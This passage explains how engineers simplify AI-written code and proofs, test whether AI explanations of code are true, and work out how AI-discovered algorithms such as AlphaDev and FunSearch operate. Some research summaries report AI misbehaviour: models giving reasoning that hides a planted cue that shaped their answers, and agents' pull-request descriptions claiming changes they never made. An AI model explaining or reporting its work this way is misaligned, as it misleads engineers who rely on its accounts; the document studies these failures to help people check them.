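The line that returns 0 also looks removable. If every department in the tests has at least one employee, the tests still pass without it. But the program will then divide by zero the first time someone runs it on a new department with no staff. The team should keep the line and add a test with an empty department, so that nobody removes the line later. Whether 0 is the right answer for an empty department is a separate question, because changing the answer would not be a simplification. The ten lines become three:

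```
function average_pay(staff)
    if staff is empty then return 0
    return (sum of everyone's pay) / (length of staff)
```

### The main techniques

Many programming tools can find unused code such as "highest" by tracing which parts of a program refer to which others, but they can miss uses from outside the program. Usage records can also be misleading, since a function that has not run for eleven months may still be needed to prepare the annual tax return.

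Delta debugging removes code without analyzing what it means. A tool deletes a large piece and checks whether a chosen property still holds. If so, it keeps the deletion. When no large piece can go, the tool tries smaller ones, and it stops when it cannot delete any single line. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller devised the method to track down faults. If a thousand-line file crashes a compiler, the property is "the compiler still crashes", and the tool may cut the file to a few lines. To simplify a program, the property would be "all the tests pass". On the original average-pay function, the tool would correctly delete both lines about "highest", but without a test for an empty department it would also delete the line that prevents division by zero.

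Merging duplicates replaces several copies of the same code with one shared function, so engineers have to make a correction only once. Merging is a mistake when the copies match only by coincidence. For example, if hourly and salaried staff have the same overtime rate this year, engineers will have to split the merged function when one rate changes.

A library routine can often replace a home-made one, and its many users will probably have found most of its faults, but the two may still differ in small ways. Suppose a list contains Ann and Ben, who earn the same, followed by Cy, who earns less. When Fung's program sorts the list by pay, it returns Cy, Ben, Ann, while many built-in routines keep Ann ahead of Ben. Tests that sort plain numbers would not reveal the difference.

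Equality saturation is meant to keep one simplification from blocking another. Take the expression (a × 2) / 2. A tool that first replaces a × 2 with a + a, because addition is faster, may have no rule for simplifying (a + a) / 2. Equality saturation keeps both forms and continues to apply rules to each. It finds that (a × 2) / 2 equals a × (2 / 2), which equals a × 1, which equals a. It then chooses the form that scores best on a measure the engineer has set. The number of forms can grow until the tool runs out of time or memory, and a wrong rule can produce a wrong result. For example, if a computer stores numbers in 32 bits, a × 2 can be too large to store, and (a × 2) / 2 then does not equal a.

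### Where the excess lies in AI-written code

Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code is bloated, partly because they measure different things. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had AI agents build programs in stages, extending their own code as the requirements changed. It counted a line as verbose if it duplicated other code or matched one of 137 wasteful patterns. On average, 44% of the agents' lines were verbose, compared with 19% in 473 public Python projects, and the share rose during 75.5% of the agents' runs. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with near-identical branches for each of seven settings. Some of the patterns came from wasteful code that agents had written, which probably exaggerates the gap.

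Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated functions in Python, Java and C had about half as many lines as human-written ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication between files in human-written code, though AI-written code had slightly more duplicated passages per file.

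Evidence from Google suggests that short functions can still do unnecessary work. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* that the median AI-written function had 11 lines, compared with 15 for the median human-written one, and that warnings about dead or redundant code were about equally common. But the AI-written code had about twice as many loops and called standard library routines much less often. Over a year, computing use grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The comparison was observational, so differences in the tasks may explain part of these results.

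*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) similarly found that agents more often wrote code that did the same job as other code but was worded differently. Yet human reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents' work. If these findings are typical, replacing custom routines with existing ones will often help more than deleting unused lines.

Asking for tidy code at the start helps only for a while. When Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a list of bad habits to avoid, verbosity fell by about a third but in most cases still grew from stage to stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed fewer stages correctly with the list (9.2%) than without it (14.8%).

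### Shortening machine-written proofs

Machine-written proofs are easier to simplify safely because the proof checker immediately confirms whether a shorter version still proves the same theorem. They also contain plenty that can be cut. The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, had a far shorter version within days. AI systems that learn to prove theorems are usually rewarded for any valid proof, however long. The AI system Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 16 times as long as the same argument in ordinary language.

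In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs. They had no collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so the model had to generate its own training examples. It wrote four simplified versions of each of 145,000 machine-written proofs, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The shortest valid version became a training example if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. After training on these examples, the model repeated the process starting from the shortened proofs. This method, called expert iteration, ran for three rounds.

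Another version of the model was trained with two rounds of expert iteration and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded it in proportion to the share of the proof it removed. Its single attempts were better but more alike. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, one attempt shortened proofs by an average of 64%, compared with 49% for the model trained only by expert iteration. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a harder university competition, the best of 32 attempts shortened proofs by only 21%, compared with 26% for the model trained only by expert iteration.

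For their main results, Gu and colleagues applied the expert-iteration model repeatedly, each time starting from the shortest valid proof so far. After eight rounds, proofs were on average 87.9% shorter on MiniF2F and 57.2% shorter on PutnamBench. With many more attempts per proof, the model also shortened four of Seed-Prover's IMO proofs by 44% to 54%, an average of just under 50%. The longest shortened proof still had more than 20,000 tokens (the small units of text used to measure length), so it would still be hard to read.

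A program can remove some of the excess without a language model. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes one that tries 15 standard proof commands in place of longer steps, merges near-duplicate facts, and deletes unused facts and steps. Lean then checks the edited proof. One pass shortened a set of MiniF2F proofs by 19.7%. Repeating the pass until nothing changed raised the reduction to 27.5%, because one edit often makes another possible. Merging accounted for less than 1% of the edits.

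The same program saved only 0.27% on human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Much of what it cut from the MiniF2F proofs was probably leftover material from the AI system's search, which a person would have removed. But the program also saved only 1.3% on proofs by another AI system, AxiomProver, so machine-written proofs don't always contain so much leftover material.

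In 2026 researchers also built systems that direct general-purpose models instead of training a specialized one. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a searchable collection of 9,237 simplification strategies. The model shortened the MiniF2F and PutnamBench proofs from the *ProofOptimizer* study by 88% and 70%, and proofs from four research projects by 20% to 34%.

### What counts as simpler

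A simpler program may have fewer lines, fewer ideas or fewer places to edit when something changes. Length is a popular measure of simplicity because a computer can count it. Fung's sorting program has only three lines, but many programmers would find a longer textbook routine easier to follow. If the inner loop of Fung's program stops just before position i, the program still has three lines, but the reader has one less idea to understand because the position of the largest number no longer matters.

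*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of ideas a reader has to hold at once. Its system picks out fragments of a long proof, designs general helper theorems to cover them, proves these, and rewrites the main proof to use them. One 86-line proof contained a long argument that a particular sequence of fractions approaches zero. A Claude Code agent working in a single session moved the argument into a separate theorem almost unchanged, which left 84 lines. *Proof-Refactor* instead proved the general theorem that a sequence converges to a point if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of that point. An existing Mathlib theorem then covered most of the remaining argument, and the proof fell to 52 lines.

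A shorter version can be less readable. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, the Claude Code agent removed 8.3% of the words and *Proof-Refactor* only 4.5%, but *Proof-Refactor* scored higher for readability, 4.26 against 3.99. This evidence is modest, because the scores came from an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers about the better version in only 75% of the cases they checked. In a further comparison, *Proof-Refactor* had a higher average score but lost more often than it won, 52% to 39%.

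A shorter proof can also take longer to check. Gu and colleagues found cases where their model had replaced a quick argument with a short command that tries every possibility. When Lu and colleagues chose strategies only to shorten proofs, checking time on MiniF2F doubled on average, because a few proofs took many times longer to check. When they chose strategies that had saved time before, checking time fell by 30%.

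Length also doesn't reliably predict whether a proof will still work after software updates. Lu and colleagues tested their shortened proofs and the originals on later versions of Lean and Mathlib. Of 194 MiniF2F proofs, 166 of the shortened versions still worked on the latest version tested, compared with 140 of the originals. On PutnamBench, however, more of the longer originals still worked. Before asking an AI system to simplify a solution, a team therefore has to decide whether it wants the result to be easier to read, run or change.

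### How often simplification changes behaviour

Ordinary programs seldom have a proof checker to catch a bad simplification. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the original if they could not do so safely. Dristi and Dwyer ran 3,538 rewrites and their originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate was about 26% for simplification and similar for speeding up.

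The programs' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, and faults that tests miss are the most likely to reach users. If all the correct rewrites passed, about 7% of the passing rewrites were faulty. The test suites were small, averaging between 3 and 21 tests per program, and the models were well behind today's best.

Newer agents also make such mistakes, especially in large rewrites. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents using models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 could make software faster without changing its behaviour. Of 1,080 attempts, 774 (72%) passed hidden tests for unchanged behaviour. The rate was 86.5% when agents edited the existing code, but 32.6% when they rewrote a whole package in another language. Speeding up a program often takes bolder changes than simplifying it, so simplification may preserve behaviour more often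 than these figures suggest. Precise instructions do not remove the risk. In *CodeTaste* (2026), agents received detailed plans for each refactoring, but GPT-5.2 passed the tests only 76% of the time, and two other agents passed 47% and 43% of the time.

A change that looks harmless in one file can break another. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) examined 1,455 AI refactorings of single Java files. It detected breakage in other code that relied on the changed file in 7.3% of cases, and 19.9% of the refactorings failed an automatic check for equivalent behaviour. The study's screening method labelled 93.8% as high risk, which means they need review, not that they failed. Of the 65 refactorings with conclusive test results, 60 passed.

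Human review does not stop every bad change. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers accepted 322 of 438 refactorings that AI agents had proposed, including some that introduced new security issues.

Protection against rare events is especially easy to remove by mistake, because it does nothing most of the time. The Therac-20, an earlier relative of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, had a similar software fault, but separate hardware prevented the fault from causing overdoses. The Therac-25's designers left that hardware out and relied on software. Before deleting a check that never seems to trigger, a team should find out what it was for, or construct an input that triggers it and run that input with the check removed.

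Each extra round of simplification is another chance to make such a mistake, and most rounds after the first bring little benefit. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to refactor each of 60 already fairly clean Java programs ten times in a row. Complexity and quality warnings fell sharply after the first request and then levelled off, but later rounds added code and made its parts more dependent on one another. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and some resumed editing after declaring the work complete. The test was deliberately hard because the simulated user never gave a reason for asking again. A team can avoid the problem by asking for one pass, and for another only if someone can point to a part that is still hard to follow.

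## Getting an explanation and testing whether it is true

Even after a program has been simplified, the quickest way for an engineer to start learning how it works is usually to ask an AI system. The explanation will probably be clear and confident even if it is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the program actually works, and an engineer can test this before fully understanding the program.

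### Five questions about one function

Suppose a payroll program contains this function, which shares a bonus among a team. Amounts are in pence, staff is the number of people, and div is division that returns a whole number.

```
function split_bonus(total, staff)
    share = total div staff
    left = total - share * staff
    for i from 1 to staff
        if i <= left then pay[i] = share + 1
        else pay[i] = share
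    return pay
```

| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It splits the bonus as evenly as whole pence allow, and the people listed first get any extra pennies. Sharing 100 pence among three people gives 34, 33 and 33. | The code |
| How does it do it? | It works out an equal share in whole pence, counts the pennies left over, and adds one penny to that many payments. | The code |
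| When does it fail? | When there are no staff, and in some languages when the bonus is negative. | The code, the rules of the language, and the inputs that occur in practice |
| Why this design? | Perhaps the longest-serving staff come first in the list, or perhaps nobody thought about who gets the extra penny. | Records of the decision, if there are any |
| What did the designer reject? | Perhaps rounding each share to the nearest penny, which would pay out only 99 pence in the example. | Records of the decision, if there are any |

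A model can work out what the function does and how it does it from the code, though it may misread them. Predicting when the function fails also requires knowledge of the programming language. For example, if the company takes back 100 pence from three people, the repayments add up correctly in Python, where whole-number division rounds down. In Java, whole-number division rounds towards zero, so each person repays 33 pence and the total is a penny short.

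The reasons for the design are not in the code. If an engineer asks a model for them, it can still give a sensible reason, such as a policy of rewarding long service, but the engineer cannot tell from the answer whether that policy ever existed. Melo (2026) argues in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* that coding assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project, what the alternatives were or what trade-offs it involves.

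Records made during the work are a better source of reasons than the model's later explanations. Merino and colleagues point out that people can later study an agent's discarded alternatives and intermediate steps. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) describes a way to summarise the reasons for a change from project documents and link each summary to the sentences behind it. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the agent asks the programmer to make design decisions as the work proceeds and links each decision to a description of how the code should behave. A team without such a record should treat any reason the model offers as a guess.

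### A model's account of its own reasons

The model that wrote the function may also be unable to explain its choice reliably. In a new session, it has only the code and whatever notes the team kept. Even in the original session, its stated reasoning may differ from what produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts a test in which researchers planted a cue in the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The cue changed the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which mistakes are inserted into the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that reasoning.

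Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what an engineer needs: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

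```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so it seems to contain some information about the model that the other explanation lacks.

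However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that because the numbers were equal it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

These experiments did not involve code, so the rates may differ for programming decisions. They still give engineers a reason to treat a model's explanation of why it chose a line of code differently from its explanation of what the line does. Engineers can check what the line does by running the program, but they can't check the model's reasons that way. Researchers have tried to train models to give more faithful reasoning, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*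 (2026), improvements on one measure may not carry over to others.

### Four tests of an explanation

It helps to get the explanation from a model that was not given the original request, because a model that has the request may describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does. *claimcheck* (2026) automates a similar check for formal specifications. One model restates the specification in plain words without access to the request, and a second model compares the restatement with the request. Giving the second model the specification as well made the results worse in every language tested.

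An engineer can test an explanation by using it to predict the output on a new input. Suppose the model's explanation of split_bonus, which splits a bonus among three people, is that it "divides the bonus equally and gives the first person the extra penny if there is one". This fits the example of 100 pence. Without looking at the code, the engineer uses the explanation to predict the result for 101 pence, which should be 34, 33 and 33. The function actually returns 34, 34 and 33, so the explanation is wrong. The new input has to differ from the model's own examples in a way that could matter. An input of 103 pence would not have exposed the error because, like 100 pence, it leaves one penny over.

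**Predicting the effect of an edit.** An explanation can match every output and still be wrong about how the function works. Suppose the model claims that split_bonus deals out pennies one at a time, like cards, until the money runs out. Dealing would always give the same payments, but it isn't how the function works. To test the explanation, the engineer asks what would happen if "i <= left" became "i < left". Under the correct explanation, one person fewer would get an extra penny, so the payments would total a penny too little whenever the bonus did not divide exactly. When the engineer runs the edited function on 101 pence, it pays 34, 33 and 33, which is a penny short as predicted. The card-dealing explanation gives no basis for a prediction, because nothing in it corresponds to that comparison.

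**An engineer can test an explanation by having someone rebuild the code from it.** The engineer asks a colleague or an AI system that has not seen the code to write the function from the explanation, the function's name and its inputs, then runs both versions on many inputs and compares the results. For example, "It splits the bonus as evenly as whole pence allow" is true but doesn't specify who gets any extra pennies. The rebuilt function could therefore split 100 pence among three people as 33, 33 and 34, when the original gives the extra penny to someone other than the last person. An explanation that repeats the code line by line will also pass this test, without helping anyone understand the code.

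**Turn each claim into an assertion.** The description of split_bonus in the table becomes three conditions for the program to check while it runs:

```
assert sum(pay) = total
assert max(pay) - min(pay) <= 1
assert no payment is larger than the one before it
```

Together these allow only one result for any bonus and number of staff. In Java, the first one would fail when the company took back 100 pence. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can check a sentence such as "the list should be sorted before merging" directly against a running program, but an assertion in the right place can test whether the list is sorted.

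Assertions also remain useful when the code changes. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) tested a method for judging whether a code change had made a stored claim false. The method's precision was 79% when the claims were written as code and 71% when the same claims were written in prose.

The weak point is the translation from words to code. *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025) describes a tool that turned programmers' comments into tests and found 107 apparent violations. Only 45 were real faults, and the tool could have caused some of the 62 false alarms by misreading comments. *Viverra* (2026) works in the opposite direction, first verifying assertions and then having a model translate them into plain-language comments beside the code. The assertions are proven, but the model could still mistranslate them.

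For a short function, predicting one or two outputs takes a minute and is the sensible first test. Assertions are worth the extra work for claims that people will rely on for months. An engineer who is about to change the code needs the edit test most, because it is the only one of the four tests aimed at how the code works.

### AfterVibe

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, applied the rebuilding test to 72 real changes that developers at a large company had made by conversing with an AI assistant. The procedure has three steps:

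1. A model reads the change and the conversation, and writes an explanation. It covers the purpose, the essential design decisions, the facts that a programmer could not find in the existing code, and a list of required behaviours.
2. A fresh agent gets only this explanation and the code as it was before the change, and writes the change again.
3. Graders score the new version out of 6. Tests from the original session count for 3 points, a list of behavioural conditions for 2, and a model's overall judgement for 1.

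The conditions come from the original session, so leaving something out of the explanation does not remove it from the grading. The average score was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the agent worked from the summaries developers had written for their reviewers. Those summaries were at a disadvantage because the reviewers would have had the code in front of them.

One of the changes was to a tool that deletes leftover records. The developer's summary correctly described the main idea of looking for records first and deleting only those that exist. It did not mention that the tool must count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The version rebuilt from the summary merged the two counts, did not compile, and scored 0.5. AfterVibe's explanation included the rule, and the version built from it scored 6, although the explanation was less than a tenth as long as the change.

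When a rebuild fell short, another model compared it with the original and rewrote the explanation to add what was missing. Up to three rounds raised the average score to 5.74. Part of that rise comes from keeping the best of several attempts. The rewriting model could also see which condition had failed, so the higher score is like a score on tests the model could see.

An explanation can score well by copying the code, so Paltenghi and Chandra also measured copying. Explanations written with instructions to preserve implementation details scored 5.55, but they contained 63% of the change's distinctive names and values, compared with 39% for the standard explanations. The grading also misses some broken code. When the researchers deleted about half of each correct change, the damaged code still met all its behavioural conditions in 47% of cases.

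They suggest that people could eventually review such explanations instead of code, but have not yet tested this with reviewers. A successful rebuild shows that the explanation is enough for an AI agent that can search the rest of the codebase, but a person may need more. Comparing the rebuilt code with the original also cannot reveal faults that the original already had.

### Errors in AI-written summaries

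Dristi and Dwyer (2026, *SONAR*) graded 11 models' short summaries of 500 Python functions by having a model rebuild each function from its summary. A summary's score was the share of generated inputs on which the rebuilt function and the original gave the same output. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88, and Phi-3.5 Mini, a far smaller model, averaged 0.82. The rebuilding model's mistakes also lower these scores. None of the models is current.

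The study gives a strong reason to run code when judging a summary. From their annotations, Dristi and Dwyer obtained 84 pairs of summaries in which one was clearly more correct. The rebuilding score ranked the more correct summary higher in 96% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and the summaries, did so in 60% and 51%. A summary's fluency had almost no relationship with how well other models could carry out programming tasks from it.

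Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, had three people check 300 summaries that GPT-4 and two open models had written of functions from real projects. Of the errors they found, 35% were wrong descriptions of what the code did, often because the model had misinterpreted another function that the code relied on. Another 33% were statements about purpose or context that the code did not support, like an invented reason for split_bonus. Most of the rest were wrong types or names. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often a summary contains one.

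Answers to specific questions about code may be even less reliable. On average, models gave answers containing invented information to 58% of the questions in *RubberDuckBench* (2026), but the benchmark had only 15 questions and tested older models such as OpenAI's o3.

Descriptions of an agent's own changes seem better. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 changes that agents submitted for review and flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as badly mismatched with the code. The true rate may be higher, because their method relied on clues such as length and the types of file mentioned, and it missed 45% of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked. Among the mismatches that people classified, the most common kind (45%) was a description of changes the agent never made. A reviewer can catch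 many of these by checking that each change in the description appears in the code.

### Confidence without understanding

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-generated assertion about its output. Some assertions came with a plain-language explanation, which could be exact, incomplete, too strict or wrong. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

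Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Incomplete explanations did the most harm. Participants who saw them were less accurate than those who saw exact ones, yet more confident than those who saw none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). Every statement in an incomplete explanation can be true, so a reader who checks each one against the code finds no errors and may not notice what is missing. Participants who accepted an incorrect assertion decided in 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who rejected it.

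*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard people worked with how hard they felt they were working. Twenty computing students each read six pieces of Java code, of about 30 to 70 lines, and could ask Google's Gemini about three of them. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. After each piece, the students answered four questions without the AI but with the code still visible.

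With AI help, the students' reaction times were 11.2% slower, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Despite the paper's title, the AI did not make the work feel measurably easier. Average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Reaction times were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the AI was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that the students had built a weaker mental picture of the code, though they acknowledge that a higher load can also indicate deeper engagement.

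Students got full marks on about half of the pieces of code, so the quiz was too easy to settle whether AI helps. Their comments afterwards show that AI can hurt when its explanation replaces reading the code. Roughly a quarter of the students used it this way, and one of them reported missing "a lot of vital information" as a result. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) similarly found that programmers performed better on existing code with GitHub Copilot, but their comprehension did not differ significantly on any type of question.

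### Explanations that help

Programmers seem to understand code better when explanations appear beside it rather than in a chat window. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations next to the code they describe. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in the same editor. With Ivie, a reader can immediately compare an explanation with the line beside it, but with a chatbot they have to find the code the reply refers to. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that explanations attached to highlighted lines also raised reviewers' trust, which is an advantage only if the explanations are right.

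For longer programs, an engineer can ask for an overview first and then for the details of the parts that matter. Merino and colleagues recommend this order for diagrams of software, and also recommend that every view link back to the data behind it. For split_bonus, the overview would be one sentence about sharing a bonus evenly, with each part of the sentence linked to the lines that carry it out. Most of White's students used the AI roughly this way, as a guide to the program's structure, and checked what it told them against the code.

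Engineers can also ask for counterexamples, which are inputs that would make a claim false, and run the code on them. One function in Kaufman and Murali's experiment returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about this function failed when a shared number appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion realised it was wrong. The lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] reveal the error, because the correct result is [1] and the assertion requires [1, 1].

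## Working out how an unfamiliar algorithm works

Sometimes nobody can give an explanation that passes these tests. The AI system's own account may be wrong, or the method may be so new that no textbook covers it. An engineer can then find out how the solution works by experimenting on it.

### Six steps

1. Run the solution on the smallest inputs, where a person can follow everything.
2. Record the intermediate values as well as the output.
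3. Remove or freeze one part at a time and measure what gets worse.
4. Look for symmetries, meaning changes that make no difference, and for quantities that stay the same throughout.
5. State a conjecture about how the solution works, precise enough to be wrong.
6. Try to break the conjecture with inputs chosen for that purpose.

Suppose an engineer has Fung's sorting program but has never heard the idea behind it. They run it on 2, 4, 1, 3 and print the list after each pass of the outer loop:

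```
start           2 4 1 3
after pass 1    4 2 1 3
after pass 2    2 4 1 3
after pass 3    1 2 4 3
after pass 4    1 2 3 4
```

The engineer can see in the printout that after each pass, the numbers are in order up to and including the 4. The program's proof relies on this fact. Removing the redundant comparisons from the second pass onwards leaves the printout unchanged. Multiplying every number by ten doesn't change which swaps happen, so only the order of the numbers matters.

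The engineer might conjecture that the first pass swaps the largest number with the first one. This conjecture fits the list 2, 4, 1, 3, but the first pass turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, 2, where a single swap would give 3, 2, 1. A weaker conjecture, that the largest number ends up at the front, holds for all 40,320 orderings of eight different numbers, which makes it worth trying to prove for every list.

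These steps do not always lead to an explanation. Thompson froze the cells of his evolved circuit one by one and learned which mattered, but not how they worked together.

### AlphaDev's shorter sorting routine

AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind system that built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct, fast ones. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine.

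They traced the saving to one step. Call the three numbers A, B and C. By this point the routine has already put the last two in order, so B is no larger than C. The rest of the routine computes:

```
first output  = min(A, B)        (the human version used min(A, B, C))
second output = max(min(A, C), B)
third output  = max(A, C)
```

Leaving C out of the first line is safe because C cannot be smaller than B. With A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, the outputs are 1, 2, 3. Without the earlier step, the numbers would still be 3, 2, 1, and the outputs would be 2, 2, 3, losing the 1. So a programmer who reuses the shortcut must keep the step before it.

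The same argument applies to larger sorting routines that contain this pattern. AlphaDev found a second shortcut in a routine for eight numbers, and the researchers explained it the same way, by identifying a relation that earlier steps guarantee. They translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and these became part of a standard library used by millions of programmers. The new versions were up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000.

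An exhaustive search that took more than three days showed that no routine for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. The same search is infeasible for four or more numbers. The shortest routine is not necessarily the fastest. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a straightforward human-written version that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. In one benchmark run, AlphaDev's routine took about 24% longer than this version, after subtracting the benchmark's own overhead. A single run is weak evidence about speed, but an engineer who knows why a shortcut is correct still doesn't know how fast it will run on a particular processor.

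### The symmetry in FunSearch's program

FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that produce good answers rather than for the answers themselves. A language model writes variations on a short program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as starting points. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

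In this problem, each point is a list of n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. Lines that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

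FunSearch changed only one function, which gives each point a priority. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line, so the result is always a valid cap set, however strange the function is. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a function that produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs produced one that large. The researchers noticed that the priority depended on whether coordinates the same distance from each end of the list were equal. This helped them write a simpler construction of the same set by hand.

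Reading the code was even more useful in a related problem about admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. A function that FunSearch found for 12 coordinates treated them as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set itself and found a matching symmetry, in which rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. That left far fewer possibilities, so the search could handle 15 and 24 coordinates.

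Mathematicians measure progress by a number C, defined so that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points when n is large. The best proven lower limit on C was 2.2180. FunSearch's first program raised it to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code. The upper limit is 2.756, so most of the gap remains. The researchers also did not learn whether the largest cap sets have this symmetry, and a search restricted to symmetric sets would miss any that do not.

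The largest set they found contains 237,984 lists of coordinates, but a program of a few lines generates it. The grouping would have been much harder to spot in a printout of the lists than in the program.

### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, applies the same approach to whole programs. One of its results is a rule that helps Borg, the system that runs Google's data centres, assign jobs to machines. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The announcement also lists the advantages of readable code: engineers can interpret and debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily.

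Such reading revealed the strategy in FunSearch's rules for a similar problem. The task is to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. A common rule called best fit puts an item of size 3 into a bin with 4 units of space left rather than one with 7, leaving a gap of 1 that may never be filled. FunSearch's rules use the fuller bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually use one with more room. In a test with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more.

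An engineer who understands this can also see when the advantage might disappear, which they could not learn from a neural network with the same score. For example, if many items of size 1 start to arrive, small gaps are no longer wasted, and the team should test the rule again.

The code is readable partly because of how these systems write and choose programs. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* points out that a language model tends to write complete programs in a familiar style, while older evolutionary systems change programs at random. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses which ones to build on. A team can use both ideas by asking an AI system for a short program that generates the answer, instead of the answer alone.

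### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

A 4×4 matrix is a grid of 16 numbers. Multiplying two of them by the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48. Like Strassen's, it adds and subtracts entries of each matrix, multiplies the results in pairs, and combines the products so that the unwanted terms cancel. Anyone with algebra software can confirm that the terms cancel, but this does not explain why the scheme works.

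Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, looked for its symmetries. They used the fact that, for any matrix V with an inverse,

```
(A × V) × (V⁻¹ × B) = A × B
```

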